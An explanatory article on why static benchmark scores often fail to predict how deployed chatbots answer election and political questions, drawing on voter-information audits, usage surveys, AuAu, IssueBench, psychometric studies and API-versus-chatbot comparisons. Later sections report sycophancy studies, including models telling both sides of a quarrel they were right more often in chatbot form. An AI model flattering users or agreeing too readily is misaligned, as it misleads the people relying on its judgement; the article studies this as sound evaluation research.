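# Gaps between static benchmark results and model behaviour in real political and information environments

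## Benchmarks, deployed chatbots and political questions

Language models are programs that generate text from patterns in the very large amounts of writing companies train them on. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. Researchers, companies and regulators usually compare models by benchmark, giving each model the same questions and scoring the answers by the same rule. A chatbot adds instructions, web search and filters to the model, and a question about an election comes from a particular person in a particular place, perhaps a week before a deadline. A model can therefore score well on a test about elections while the chatbot gives a voter a wrong answer, or score poorly while the chatbot answers correctly.

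Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, define a benchmark as a combination of test data and performance metrics that represents a task and that researchers share to compare models. The test data pair each input with a desired output, and the metric turns the model's outputs into a score, usually a single number. In a static benchmark, the prompts (the texts given to the model) and the scoring rule stay fixed, and evaluators run the model under controlled conditions. Such tests cost little, and developers can repeat them throughout a model's development. The European Union's AI Act also uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

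A deployed system is the product that people use, which includes the model and its hidden instructions, search, filters, memory and interface. People may reach the same model through several access surfaces, such as a website, a phone app, a search page or an application programming interface (API). An API lets a developer's software send prompts to the model directly, and most evaluators use one.

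### One question by two routes

Suppose that a voter in Ohio asks, some weeks before an election, "Can I still register?"

A test author cannot use the voter's question as written, because the answer depends on the place, date and election. The author might rewrite it as "What is the last day to register to vote in Ohio for the general election of November 3, 2026?" and copy the answer from the state's election website. This version is easier because the model no longer has to work out which state and election the voter means. A script then sends the prompt through the API, with no earlier conversation. The evaluator decides beforehand whether the model may search the web and how much randomness to allow in its choice of words.

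Scoring can also change the result. If the test offers five dates to choose from, the model may reach the right one by elimination. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six systems, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on one day's news questions from April 2026, with and without answer options. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percent lower on average without the options. The benchmark then averages the Ohio answer with all the others, so a reader of the score cannot tell whether the model got the registration question wrong.

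A voter's answer from a chatbot depends first on where she asks, because a free app, a paid account and a search page may run different models. An operator, meaning a business, government or person that builds a service on someone else's model, may offer another place to ask, such as an assistant on a county's website. Before the question reaches the model, the company or operator places a system prompt in front of it, a set of instructions that the voter usually never sees. The prompt may, for instance, direct the model to send people with election questions to an official site. The system may also supply the voter's location, stored facts about the account and earlier messages. If the voter mentioned last month that she was moving to Michigan, the answer may concern Michigan.

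The next step is retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages or documents for the model to use in its answer. The system has to decide whether to search at all, turn "can I still register" into a search query, and select from the results. It may find the secretary of state's current page or a voter guide left over from 2024. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, switching off web search cut accuracy on fresh news questions by 31 to 46 percent. After retrieval, the model writes its answer with some randomness, so a second voter who asks the same question may get different wording or a different date. A filter may then block or replace the answer. The final answer may include a link to the official page, which the voter may not open.

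Evaluators know about these differences but cannot remove all of them. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism, tested six models on US election questions. Its report, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), cautions that ISD accessed five of the six through APIs, which do not necessarily include the system prompts, content filters and election safeguards of the consumer products. Other researchers have measured that gap by sending the same questions to both the APIs and the consumer products.

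### Content, task and context

Psychologists use the term ecological validity for how closely the conditions of a test resemble the conditions someone wants to draw conclusions about. Its three parts are the input, the task and the context. A test can be realistic in one and unrealistic in another. The ISD audit is a useful example because ISD took care over all three.

De la Fuente and colleagues consulted current and former election officials so that the prompts would reflect what voters ask. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, seven common to every state and eight about that state's own rules. They also wrote five leading questions per state containing false or disputed claims. These prompts are much closer to voters' concerns than a general politics quiz would be, though they are still tidier than most of what people type.

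The task is what the system has to do with the input, and picking one option from a list is a different task from writing advice that somebody will act on. The ISD team therefore marked an answer as incomplete if it was correct at its core but could still lead a voter to miss a deadline, have their ballot rejected or be turned away at the polls. Many benchmarks are less similar to the work they are meant to represent. Eriksson and colleagues cite the complaint that professional exams overemphasise what language models are good at, and that lawyers do not answer bar exam questions in their daily work.

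Context covers the place, the time, the account, the interface and any earlier conversation. The ISD audit was partly realistic in this respect. It set each query's location to the state concerned and left web search on, but it sent every prompt only once, with no account history and no follow-up.

More realistic tests are harder to control. When a test uses live search, systems tested a day apart may draw on different web pages, which may explain a difference in their scores. Suzgun and colleagues dealt with this by running all six systems in parallel on each day's questions. Resemblance to real use also doesn't establish predictive validity, which is how well a test score forecasts a separately measured behaviour in use. That needs its own evidence, and even a rather artificial test may turn out to have predictive validity.

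### How many people ask, and how

Judging whether a test resembles real use requires knowing what real use looks like. Surveys partly show this, as long as people who choose to use a chatbot are counted separately from people who see AI-written text at the top of a search page.

Few people deliberately use chatbots for news, but the share is growing. In late August 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 15 percent of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9 percent in 2025. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 65 percent never did so and only 1 percent preferred to get news this way. Worldwide, the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts weekly use for news at 10 percent, up from 7 percent a year earlier, with 17 percent in the youngest age group. Press Gazette noted that the same data show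 no rise in the United Kingdom or the United States. Pew did find an increase in the United States, but it measured use "at least sometimes" rather than use in a given week.

The most direct American figure for elections is lower. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8 percent of US adults were using chatbots for that purpose in mid-October 2026, based on a Pew survey of 5,273 people. According to a news summary of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 76 percent of these users wanted candidates' positions and 71 percent wanted to check something they had heard or read. Forty percent asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, and the same share wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. The percentages for these uses are based on only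 427 respondents, so each has a margin of error of nearly six points.

Other polls give higher numbers because they asked different people different questions. In May 2026, 15 percent of registered voters told the polling firm Change Research that they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). These voters were predicting their own behaviour, and the firm recruited its online sample partly through advertisements. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found in April that about 56 percent of adults never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, leaving many who did so at least occasionally. British figures are also higher. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a trial of the effects on political knowledge and a survey conducted around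 the 2024 general election. In the survey, 32 percent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had looked for information relevant to their vote. For the 2026 elections, the think tank Demos found that one in five UK adults used AI for information, according to the newsletter anchorchange, but Demos counted AI search services as well as chatbots.

Far more people come across AI-written answers without looking for them. In the August 2026 Pew survey, 77 percent of US adults saw AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, and 59 percent saw them often or extremely often, up from 45 percent in 2025. Eddy (2026) notes in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that the summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026*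 that when Pew asked in February 2026 about reading the summaries, rather than just seeing them, 60 percent said they read them.

Nobody has a good figure for how many AI search summaries concern politics. The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off its AI Overviews for some news queries, especially about breaking stories. But in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a US poll from July and August, 37 percent said they would go first to an internet search to verify news about the midterm elections, and 4 percent to a chatbot. Search pages are probably where most Americans see AI-written election information, and an evaluator who tests only chatbots will miss these summaries.

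Tests that stop after a single prompt leave out the most common way people use chatbots for news, which is to ask follow-up questions. Across 45 markets, 42 percent of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute that they do this.

### Why politics is hard to test with a fixed answer key

Voting rules differ from state to state and often from county to county, and legislatures, courts and officials change them between elections. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) gives some typical voter questions, including how to register, when the primary is and where the polling place is. The correct polling place varies by street. An answer key for such questions takes a lot of work to write and starts going out of date immediately. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that answers they coded as accurate in mid-June 2026 might not stay accurate.

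Other political questions, such as which candidate a voter should choose, have no agreed answer that a test author could look up on an official website. The author can reward balance, refusal or agreement with a panel of experts, but each rule involves a political judgement, and a model's score will depend on which one the author picked. Eriksson and colleagues describe the same problem in benchmarks for bias and fairness, where developers often leave these contested terms undefined and the single score then suggests a certainty that does not exist.

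Governments and campaigners can also try to influence chatbots' answers by publishing material for search systems to pick up. Earlier ISD research found that these efforts are most successful in data voids, topics on which authoritative information is sparse. A benchmark cannot detect this influence if it runs without search. Even with search, its results reflect the web only as it was on the day of the test, and interested parties may change it afterwards.

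Even a low error rate can affect many people when chatbots are widely used. If 8 percent of US adults use chatbots for election information and 40 percent of those ask about registration or voting procedure, that is about 3 percent of adults, or more than 8 million people. If each asked one question and 1 percent of the answers were wrong, more than 80,000 people would get a wrong answer. A small test can easily miss errors that rare. If each answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, a test of 100 questions will show no errors more than a third of the time, and an evaluator needs about 300 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The average score also doesn't reflect how serious each error is, since a wrong birthplace for a senator counts the same as a wrong registration deadline.

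### General criticism of benchmarks

Many of these difficulties are not specific to politics. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarking and grouped the criticisms into nine categories. One of the best documented problems is contamination, which occurs when test questions and their answers are in a model's training data, so that a high score may reflect memory. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on easy problems from a programming competition site. It regularly solved problems published before September 5, 2021, but none of the later ones. Developers seldom help outsiders check for contamination. Of 30 models in an October 2024 study, only nine came with a report on the overlap between training and test data. Contamination causes a further problem for election questions, because an answer memorised from an old test may since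 have become false.

Benchmarks also have limited coverage. AI safety tests deal almost exclusively with English, and a handful of elite institutions produced the datasets that dominate most fields. A score on such a test is therefore little evidence of how well a model will answer a voter who writes in Spanish or Hindi.

The reviewers also object that evaluators commonly run a benchmark once, without users, and then treat the result as a general fact about the model. In one study they cite, no more than ten of 24 prominent language-model benchmarks came with repeated runs or a report of statistical significance, and only four came with scripts for reproducing the results. Evaluators also rarely consider what people want from a system or do with its answers. The review is itself biased, because Eriksson and colleagues began with well-cited critical papers, followed the citations outwards,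 and kept only work whose main subject was the faults of benchmarks. This is a sound way to identify those faults, but it cannot show how common they are.

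## Testing whether a score predicts behaviour in use

To test a benchmark's predictive validity, researchers need its scores and a measurement of how the same systems behave in use, such as how often each chatbot gives voters a wrong deadline. Measuring behaviour in use usually costs far more, which is why people would like to rely on the scores.

### Level, order and average

Suppose that researchers score five chatbots on an election benchmark and then audit the public products. The figures below are invented.

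| Chatbot | Wrong answers on the benchmark | Wrong answers in use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 11% |
| B | 4% | 14% |
| C | 6% | 15% |
| D | 8% | 19% |
| E | 10% | 26% |

The benchmark ranks the chatbots in the right order but greatly underestimates how many errors each one makes in use. The prediction error, which is the gap between the forecast and the measured result, averages 11 percentage points. Rank correlation measures how well the order is predicted by comparing each chatbot's place in the two rankings. It is 1 if the two orders match, around 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the example it is 1, and it would be 0.9 if D and E had changed places in the audit. A county could therefore use this benchmark to choose the most accurate chatbot, but a regulator could not use it to estimate how many voters will get wrong answers.

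Ordinary correlation, written r, measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. It also runs from -1 to 1, and here it is 0.96. With a correlation that high, researchers who have audited some systems can use the results to correct the benchmark error rates of others. The best-fitting line through these five points predicts the error rate in use as 6.5 plus 1.75 times the benchmark error rate, which cuts the average prediction error to 1.4 points. This kind of rescaling won't help if the benchmark puts the systems in the wrong order. A related figure, R², gives the share of the differences between systems that the prediction accounts for. An R² of 0 means that the prediction does no better than guessing the average for every system, and R² can fall below 0 on systems that weren't used to fit the line.

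A benchmark can also get the level and the order right on average and still hide failures for some groups or topics. For example, a chatbot that gave wrong answers to 1 percent of English questions and 21 percent of Spanish ones would have an overall error rate of 5 percent if a fifth of the questions were in Spanish. In a real case, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, asked eight models 39 approval questions about the leaders of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. On a scale from -1 to 1, the French model Ministral-8B rated authoritarian leaders at -0.21 in English and 0.28 in Mandarin. The two ratings average 0.03, which would look like indifference.

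### Four ways to measure authoritarian answers

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, June 2026) is one of the few political benchmarks that include a test of their own predictive validity. It examines how often language models express authoritarian attitudes, and whether easy-to-run tests could replace realistic ones. The paper uses a concept from psychology called right-wing authoritarianism, which despite its name does not refer to party politics. The concept has three parts: aggression (support for harming people when the proper authority approves), submission (readiness to accept and obey authority) and conventionalism (strong commitment to traditional norms).

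The team tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States, all in English. They included DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Grok 4.1 Fast, and the results apply to those versions rather than their successors. Each model went through four tests:

- **Closed questionnaires.** The model rates its agreement with statements from 15 questionnaires that psychologists developed for people, such as "Obedience is the most important virtue that children should learn." The team asked each one ten times. Agreeing with an authoritarian statement, or disagreeing with a reversed one, counts as an authoritarian response.
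- **Open answers.** The model discusses the same statements in its own words. Three LLM judges (language models that grade other models' answers), from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, decide whether it agrees. An answer counts as authoritarian only if all three say so.
- **Scenarios.** The model chooses among five courses of action in each of 120 situations. In one, looting follows a natural disaster and the mayor proposes mandatory jail sentences. The options range from strict enforcement to rejecting punishment altogether.
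- **Realistic writing tasks.** The model writes texts in response to 1,000 requests about political issues, and a single LLM judge checks whether each text expresses any of the three attitudes without enough criticism.

The writing tasks come from an earlier benchmark, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). Röttger's team started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real chatbot conversations, kept the English ones, picked out those about politics and identified 212 issues. Four graduate students then turned real writing requests into 3,916 templates by replacing the issue with a blank and removing anything that favoured one side. They left the rest unchanged, including misspellings such as "a poeem". Combining every template with every issue in neutral, positive and negative wordings gave about 2.49 million prompts. Einwiller and colleagues drew their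 1,000 from the neutral ones.

The input and the task are therefore close to real use, at least for people who ask a chatbot to write something. The context differs from real use because the models received single prompts without a product's system prompt, web search or earlier conversation. AuAu shows how well three artificial tests predict results on a more realistic benchmark, but not how well they predict what a deployed system does. Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend that future audits cover complete systems.

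### How well the cheaper tests predicted the writing tasks

The models' estimated rates of authoritarian responses ran from 15 to 79 percent in the open answers, but only from about 1 to 7.7 percent in the writing tasks. Part of the drop probably comes from what the questionnaires count as authoritarian. One counts agreement with "People should respect social norms", and another counts agreement with "Our society needs to be made safer for ordinary people." Many people who dislike authoritarian government would agree with both. A model also has fewer chances to express such an attitude in an essay on cryptocurrency regulation than in answer to a direct question.

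Inaccurate rates from the cheaper tests would matter less if those tests still ranked the models correctly. For each test, Einwiller and colleagues correlated the models' rates on that test with their rates on the writing tasks.

| Test | Correlation with the writing tasks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Closed questionnaires | 0.01 | -0.47 to 0.61 |
| Open answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
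| Scenarios | 0.56 | -0.05 to 0.86 |

In the team's study, closed questionnaires, the cheapest and most common kind of test, did not predict which models would write authoritarian texts. The same models' answers to the same statements in their own words were a much better predictor.

These figures are uncertain. The calculation covers only 14 of the 17 models, because four were versions of one small model, Olmo 3 7B, from different stages of its training, and the team kept only the final one. A confidence interval is roughly the range of values that fit the data. For open answers, it extends from almost no relationship to a nearly perfect one. For closed questionnaires, it reaches 0.61, which is above the estimate for scenarios. AuAu has therefore not established that scenarios predict better than closed questionnaires, although they probably do.

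Another difficulty is that the rates in the writing tasks fall within a narrow range. Einwiller and colleagues name Grok 4.1, EuroLLM and GigaChat as standing out above the others. With so few models, the correlations probably depend a good deal on whether a test separates those three from the rest. The result for open answers may also be partly due to the grading, since versions of Gemma 4 helped to judge the open answers and judged all the writing tasks. If Gemma 4 is unusually strict about one model's style, that model's rate would go up on both tests.

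The team then asked whether all three cheaper tests together could replace the writing tasks. They fitted a prediction on 13 models, used it to forecast the remaining one, and repeated this until they had left out each model once. The R² was 0.35, with an interval from -0.11 to 0.67, so the combined prediction may be no better than guessing the average. The forecasts were wrong by 1.3 percentage points on average, which is about a fifth of the range between the lowest and highest models. For a model that gives authoritarian responses to 2 percent of requests, an error of that size is more than half the rate itself. Einwiller and colleagues conclude that open answers and scenarios give a useful and inexpensive signal but cannot replace realistic tests where precision matters. A sensible use would be to run the open questions on many models and then give the writing tasks to those that look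 worst, along with a few that look fine.

The three attitudes also differ in ways that the overall rates don't show. DeepSeek V3.2 showed no aggression in its open answers to the questionnaires that measure the attitudes separately. In the scenarios, it chose an aggressive option 48 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent expected by chance, and in the writing tasks its rate of aggression was 0.8 percent. Across the models, submission was the most common of the three attitudes in the writing tasks, while conventionalism was widespread in the questionnaires. Someone worried about a particular attitude, such as support for harsh treatment of minorities, would learn little from the average.

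### Correcting for an imperfect judge

All the rates for open answers and writing tasks depend on LLM judges, and judges make mistakes. If their error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of authoritarian answers that the judge catches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. If the true share of authoritarian answers is p, then

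observed rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

and solving this for p gives

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Einwiller and colleagues checked the three judges of the open answers against their own hand labels for 200 answers. The judges caught 38 percent of the authoritarian answers (a TPR of 0.38) and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the others (an FPR of 0.03). If they flag 10 percent of a model's answers, the true rate of authoritarian answers is (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03) = 0.20, or 20 percent. For example, if 200 of 1,000 answers are authoritarian, the judges catch 76 of them and wrongly flag 24 of the other 800, so they flag 100 answers, or 10 percent.

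The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's error rates. If the judge's true positive rate were 0.30 instead of 0.38, the same measured rate of 10 percent would imply a corrected rate of 26 percent. If it were 0.50, the corrected rate would be 15 percent. This uncertainty is one reason the intervals around the open-answer rates are very wide. The highest estimate, 79 percent, has an interval from 52 to 100 percent.

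The judge of the writing tasks did better, with a TPR of 0.58 and an FPR that rounds to 0.00. But authoritarian texts are so rare in these tasks that the rounding matters. If the judge flags 1 percent of texts, the true rate is 1.7 percent with an FPR of exactly zero and 1.0 percent with an FPR of 0.004. The team trained the judge on four fifths of its 296 labelled texts, which left around 60 for measuring its errors. People also found the labelling difficult. In a pilot round, before the annotators discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions, their agreement was between 0.23 and 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

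Because the formula is the same for every model, it changes the models' rates but not their ranking, except where it pushes a rate to 0 or 100 percent. It does not correct for a judge that misses more in one model's writing than in another's. To check for this, researchers would have to label answers from each model separately.

### Forced choices on political questionnaires

AuAu's result for closed questionnaires fits earlier doubts about the Political Compass Test, a website quiz that researchers have often given to language models. It has 62 statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place the respondent on left-right and libertarian-authoritarian scales. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had used the test on language models, ten of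 which pressed the model to choose one of the four answers.

In January 2024, researchers asked ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, to respond to political statements without forcing them to choose an option. Three of the four GPT versions never gave a usable answer, and the fourth gave one. Even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, chose an option for only 76 percent of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable answers, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides. A researcher who forces such a model to choose records a position it would not otherwise have taken.

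The forced answers were also unstable. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of how it "perceives" a statement, moved its position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten such rewordings, it agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others. When Röttger and colleagues let models answer freely, the positions changed again. The broad result still held across the rewordings, as both models tested with them stayed in the left-libertarian quarter every time.

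Defenders of the quiz rely on that kind of stability. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that a fixed choice cannot fully capture a political position, but argues that the test gives a consistent basis for comparing many models. It cites 2024 work by David Rozado in which different questionnaires put models' leanings in the same direction. The paper also reasonably limits its conclusions to positions on the quiz. However, agreement among questionnaires shows only that they measure something in common, which could be the way a model responds to questionnaires.

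IssueBench shows that results can be very different in a writing task. In November 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave eight models neutral requests on all 212 issues and had one of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, grade the stance of every text. Each model had a usual stance, taken in at least half of its texts, on more than 70 percent of the issues. GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 issues, and on 111 of those it was for or against rather than neutral. Some of these stances are unobjectionable, since the issues include domestic violence and the Holocaust. But on a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were closer to the opinions of Democratic voters than to those of Republican voters. Ten months earlier, GPT models had mostly declined to take sides on the quiz. The versions differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that a model's refusal to state an opinion is poor evidence that it will write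 neutrally.

### When the order comes out reversed

The clearest test of whether agreement among questionnaires is enough to predict behaviour concerns sexism, racism and morality rather than party politics. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave established questionnaires on all three to 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They then had the models do tasks in which each trait might matter: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to American cities, and giving advice on moral dilemmas.

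Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism, for example, tended to score higher on racism, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But none of the questionnaires predicted behaviour in the tasks. The relationships were negative or weak for morality and negative for sexism and racism, so models with the best sexism and racism scores tended to behave worst. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but its letters for women relied heavily on words about warmth and kindness, which can count against female applicants. Larger models in a family tended to score better on the racism questionnaire but steer Black and white users apart more.

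Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" sets off a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A buyer who chose a model by its questionnaire score might pick one of the worst. However, the study used only one task for each trait, and a different task might have given a different correlation. Counting stereotyped words in letters is also a narrow measure of sexism. The study gives a good reason not to assume that questionnaires rank models correctly, but it doesn't show that they generally rank them backwards.

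### Could questionnaires reveal hidden tendencies?

There is a serious argument that a low correlation with everyday writing doesn't count against a questionnaire. Ordinary tasks may seldom give a model occasion to show an authoritarian tendency, and safety training may suppress it in the situations that developers anticipated. Direct questions might reveal a tendency that would matter later, in an unusual conversation or under an operator's instructions. Einwiller and colleagues give this as a reason for including questionnaires in AuAu.

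The team's own data give little support to the idea that safety training hides an authoritarian tendency. If it did, a model that had not yet been through that training should show the tendency more openly. The team compared the four training stages of Olmo 3 7B. The base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, produced more authoritarian texts in the writing tasks than the later versions, but its rate was already low and comparable to those of other finished models. It scored lower on the closed questionnaires than all the later versions, so in this case training raised the questionnaire scores instead of concealing a tendency. Olmo 3 7B is one small model, and a larger one might have behaved differently.

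The team also checked whether the writing tasks had been too harmless. They compared 115 tasks on subjects likely to provoke authoritarian answers, such as corporal punishment and racism, with the other 885. Rates were higher on the 115 tasks for some models, including Grok 4.1 and GigaChat, and tended to be slightly higher overall, but there was no consistent pattern. With only 115 tasks and such low rates, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

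Other work supports a weaker version of the reply, that artificial situations can draw out more than a direct question does. Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios that grow more pressing over four stages. On a scale from 0 to 5, the models' commitment to a position averaged 3.1 when they were asked directly and 4.5 in the role-play. Some of this increase comes from the design, because the later stages include questions about what is "non-negotiable" and what the model has sacrificed. The direction of the models' leanings hardly changed, shifting by an average of 0.6 points on a 200-point scale between the first and last stages. Khetan and Khetan did not test whether those leanings appear in ordinary use.

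To show that questionnaires detect hidden tendencies, researchers would have to specify when those tendencies should appear, and then show that the models with high scores are the ones that change. AuAu's experiment with an authoritarian system prompt creates such a situation, but a model that becomes authoritarian on instruction may only be good at following instructions. The experiment doesn't test whether questionnaire scores taken beforehand predict which models become authoritarian under the prompt.

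## The same questions through the API and through the chatbot

AuAu tested models outside any chatbot product, as does most research on chatbot behaviour. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its user or agree too readily. Researchers tested models mainly through APIs in 96 percent of those studies. Klem and Peters found only one study that compared the API directly with the chatbot.

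### Layers between the model and the answer

Neumann and Singh (2025), in *Caught in the Cascade*, use the term "middle layers" for everything that changes a question on its way to the model or an answer on its way back. In their invented example, a user tells a mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The chatbot's memory adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, the operator's guidelines class the message as a workplace problem, and the safety filter escalates it as possible burnout. An audit of the model would show that it recognises distress, and an audit of the chatbot would show what help it offers, but neither would show how the middle layers turned a passing remark into an urgent case.

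Under OpenAI's published order of priority, the company's instructions override an operator's, and an operator's override the user's. If a county builds a voting assistant on an OpenAI model, its system prompt may conflict with company rules that the county cannot see. Neumann and Singh argue that each party usually knows only its own part of the system and that nobody oversees the combined effect.

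Outside evaluators can control more of the layers through an API than through a chatbot. The table below is adapted from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

| Layer | Through the API | Through the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to a model version | The evaluator names a model, but the company may change what the name refers to | The evaluator picks a name from a menu and cannot confirm which version answered |
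| System prompt | The evaluator writes one or leaves it out | The company's prompt is hidden, and leaked copies may be old or incomplete |
| Randomness and reasoning effort | The evaluator can set these for many models | The company sets them, sometimes offering a choice such as "fast" or "thinking" |
| Search and other tools | Off unless the evaluator turns them on | Often on, and some products have no off switch |
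| Memory and account | The model receives only what the evaluator sends | The evaluator can turn off visible memory features, but other account signals may remain |
| Filters and post-processing | The evaluator sees only the result | The evaluator sees only the result |

### Seven chatbots and nine benchmarks

Between March 6 and May 24, 2026, Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to seven chatbots and to the closest matching API models. The seven were GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the "fast" and "thinking" modes of Gemini 3 Flash.

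Six of the nine benchmarks test general abilities such as school mathematics (GSM8K), academic knowledge (MMLU), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande). Testing through a website is slow, so the team used a selection of 858 questions from the 28,659 in those six. The other three benchmarks were:

- **BBQ**, with 200 questions that check whether a model falls back on stereotypes about groups such as races and nationalities.
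- **AA-Omniscience**, with 200 difficult factual questions in fields including law, health and finance.
- **AITA**, with 100 pairs of posts based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each pair describes one quarrel from both sides, and a model fails if it tells both writers that they were right.

The team asked every question five times through the API and five times through the chatbot websites. On the websites, each question went into a new chat, with memory and personalisation turned off and no browser data from earlier runs. The software waited until all the sessions were ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of one another, so that a model update was unlikely to fall between the two measurements. The team turned off web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini did not allow this, so the team added a request not to search to every Gemini prompt, both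 through the API and on the website. The team scored all the answers using the same procedure.

Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs than through the chatbots (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems scored lower as chatbots, with gaps from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking.

The gap varied widely across benchmarks and models. It averaged 11.9 points on AITA, and without that benchmark the overall average falls to about 2.3. Claude Haiku 4.5 took both writers' sides in 27 percent of the AITA pairs through the API and in 56 percent as a chatbot. GPT 5.4 Thinking dropped from 94 to 75 percent on WinoGrande. But Claude Opus 4.6 got the same scores through the API and as a chatbot on two benchmarks, and GPT 5.3 Instant did better as a chatbot on three.

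The chatbots were also less consistent. Wang and colleagues measured how often two runs of the same question gave the same result, either both right or both wrong. This happened 96.9 percent of the time through the APIs and 94.8 percent of the time on the websites. GPT 5.4 Thinking had the largest drop, from 96.5 to 90.9 percent.

The paper compares the size of the gap with that of a change in model version. Through the API, GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by 4.5 points on the average benchmark, while GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 5.0 points between the API and ChatGPT. But the paper overstates the comparison when it likens the move to a chatbot to a downgrade of a full model version, because the newer model scored 1.3 points lower overall than the older one on these tests.

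### How well the rankings carried over

The average rank correlation between the API and chatbot results was 0.52, so the API results gave roughly the right order of systems but with many mistakes. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience and TruthfulQA, 0.11 on MMLU and 0.07 on GSM8K.

Much of this variation depends on how far apart the systems' scores were. On AA-Omniscience, scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent, so a shift of a few points rarely changed the order. On MMLU, they were all between about 92 and 96 percent, and the selection had only 96 questions, so each question was worth about one point. GPT 5.4 Thinking ranked second on MMLU through the API and sixth as a chatbot. Repeating the test through the API alone would probably have changed some rankings too, so switching from the API to the chatbot may not account for all of the disagreement.

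On BBQ, the two ChatGPT models changed places:

| Model | BBQ score through the API | BBQ score in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

A company choosing the less biased model from the API scores would have picked GPT 5.4 Thinking, although GPT 5.3 Instant did better in ChatGPT. However, GPT 5.4 Thinking led by two or three questions out of 200 in the API, and GPT 5.3 Instant led by about six in ChatGPT. In a separate check, the team gave BBQ to GPT 5.3 Instant from three ChatGPT accounts of the same type, and the model scored 93.9, 90.7 and 93.8 percent. That variation may be chance, but it is as large as the lead in ChatGPT. If the team had used only the second account, it would have found the two models level.

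Systems were less likely to change order between the API and the chatbot when the gap between their API scores was larger. In the scores that Wang and colleagues publish, 55 pairs of systems were more than five points apart on a benchmark through the API, and nine of those pairs changed order when the systems were tested as chatbots. Of the 126 closer pairs, excluding ties, 38 changed order.

### Trying to reproduce the chatbot through the API

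If evaluators could make the API behave like the chatbot by changing its settings, they could keep the convenience of the API and still learn about the product. Wang and colleagues first tried the system prompt. For five of the models, they placed publicly circulating copies of the companies' prompts before the benchmark questions.

Adding the prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the chatbots. Agreement between repeated runs fell from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, close to the chatbots' 94.8. But the accuracy gap barely changed. The paper reports an average absolute gap of 6.5 points without the prompts and 6.4 with them. The individual results in its appendix average about 3.8 and 4.2 points instead, and these show no reduction either.

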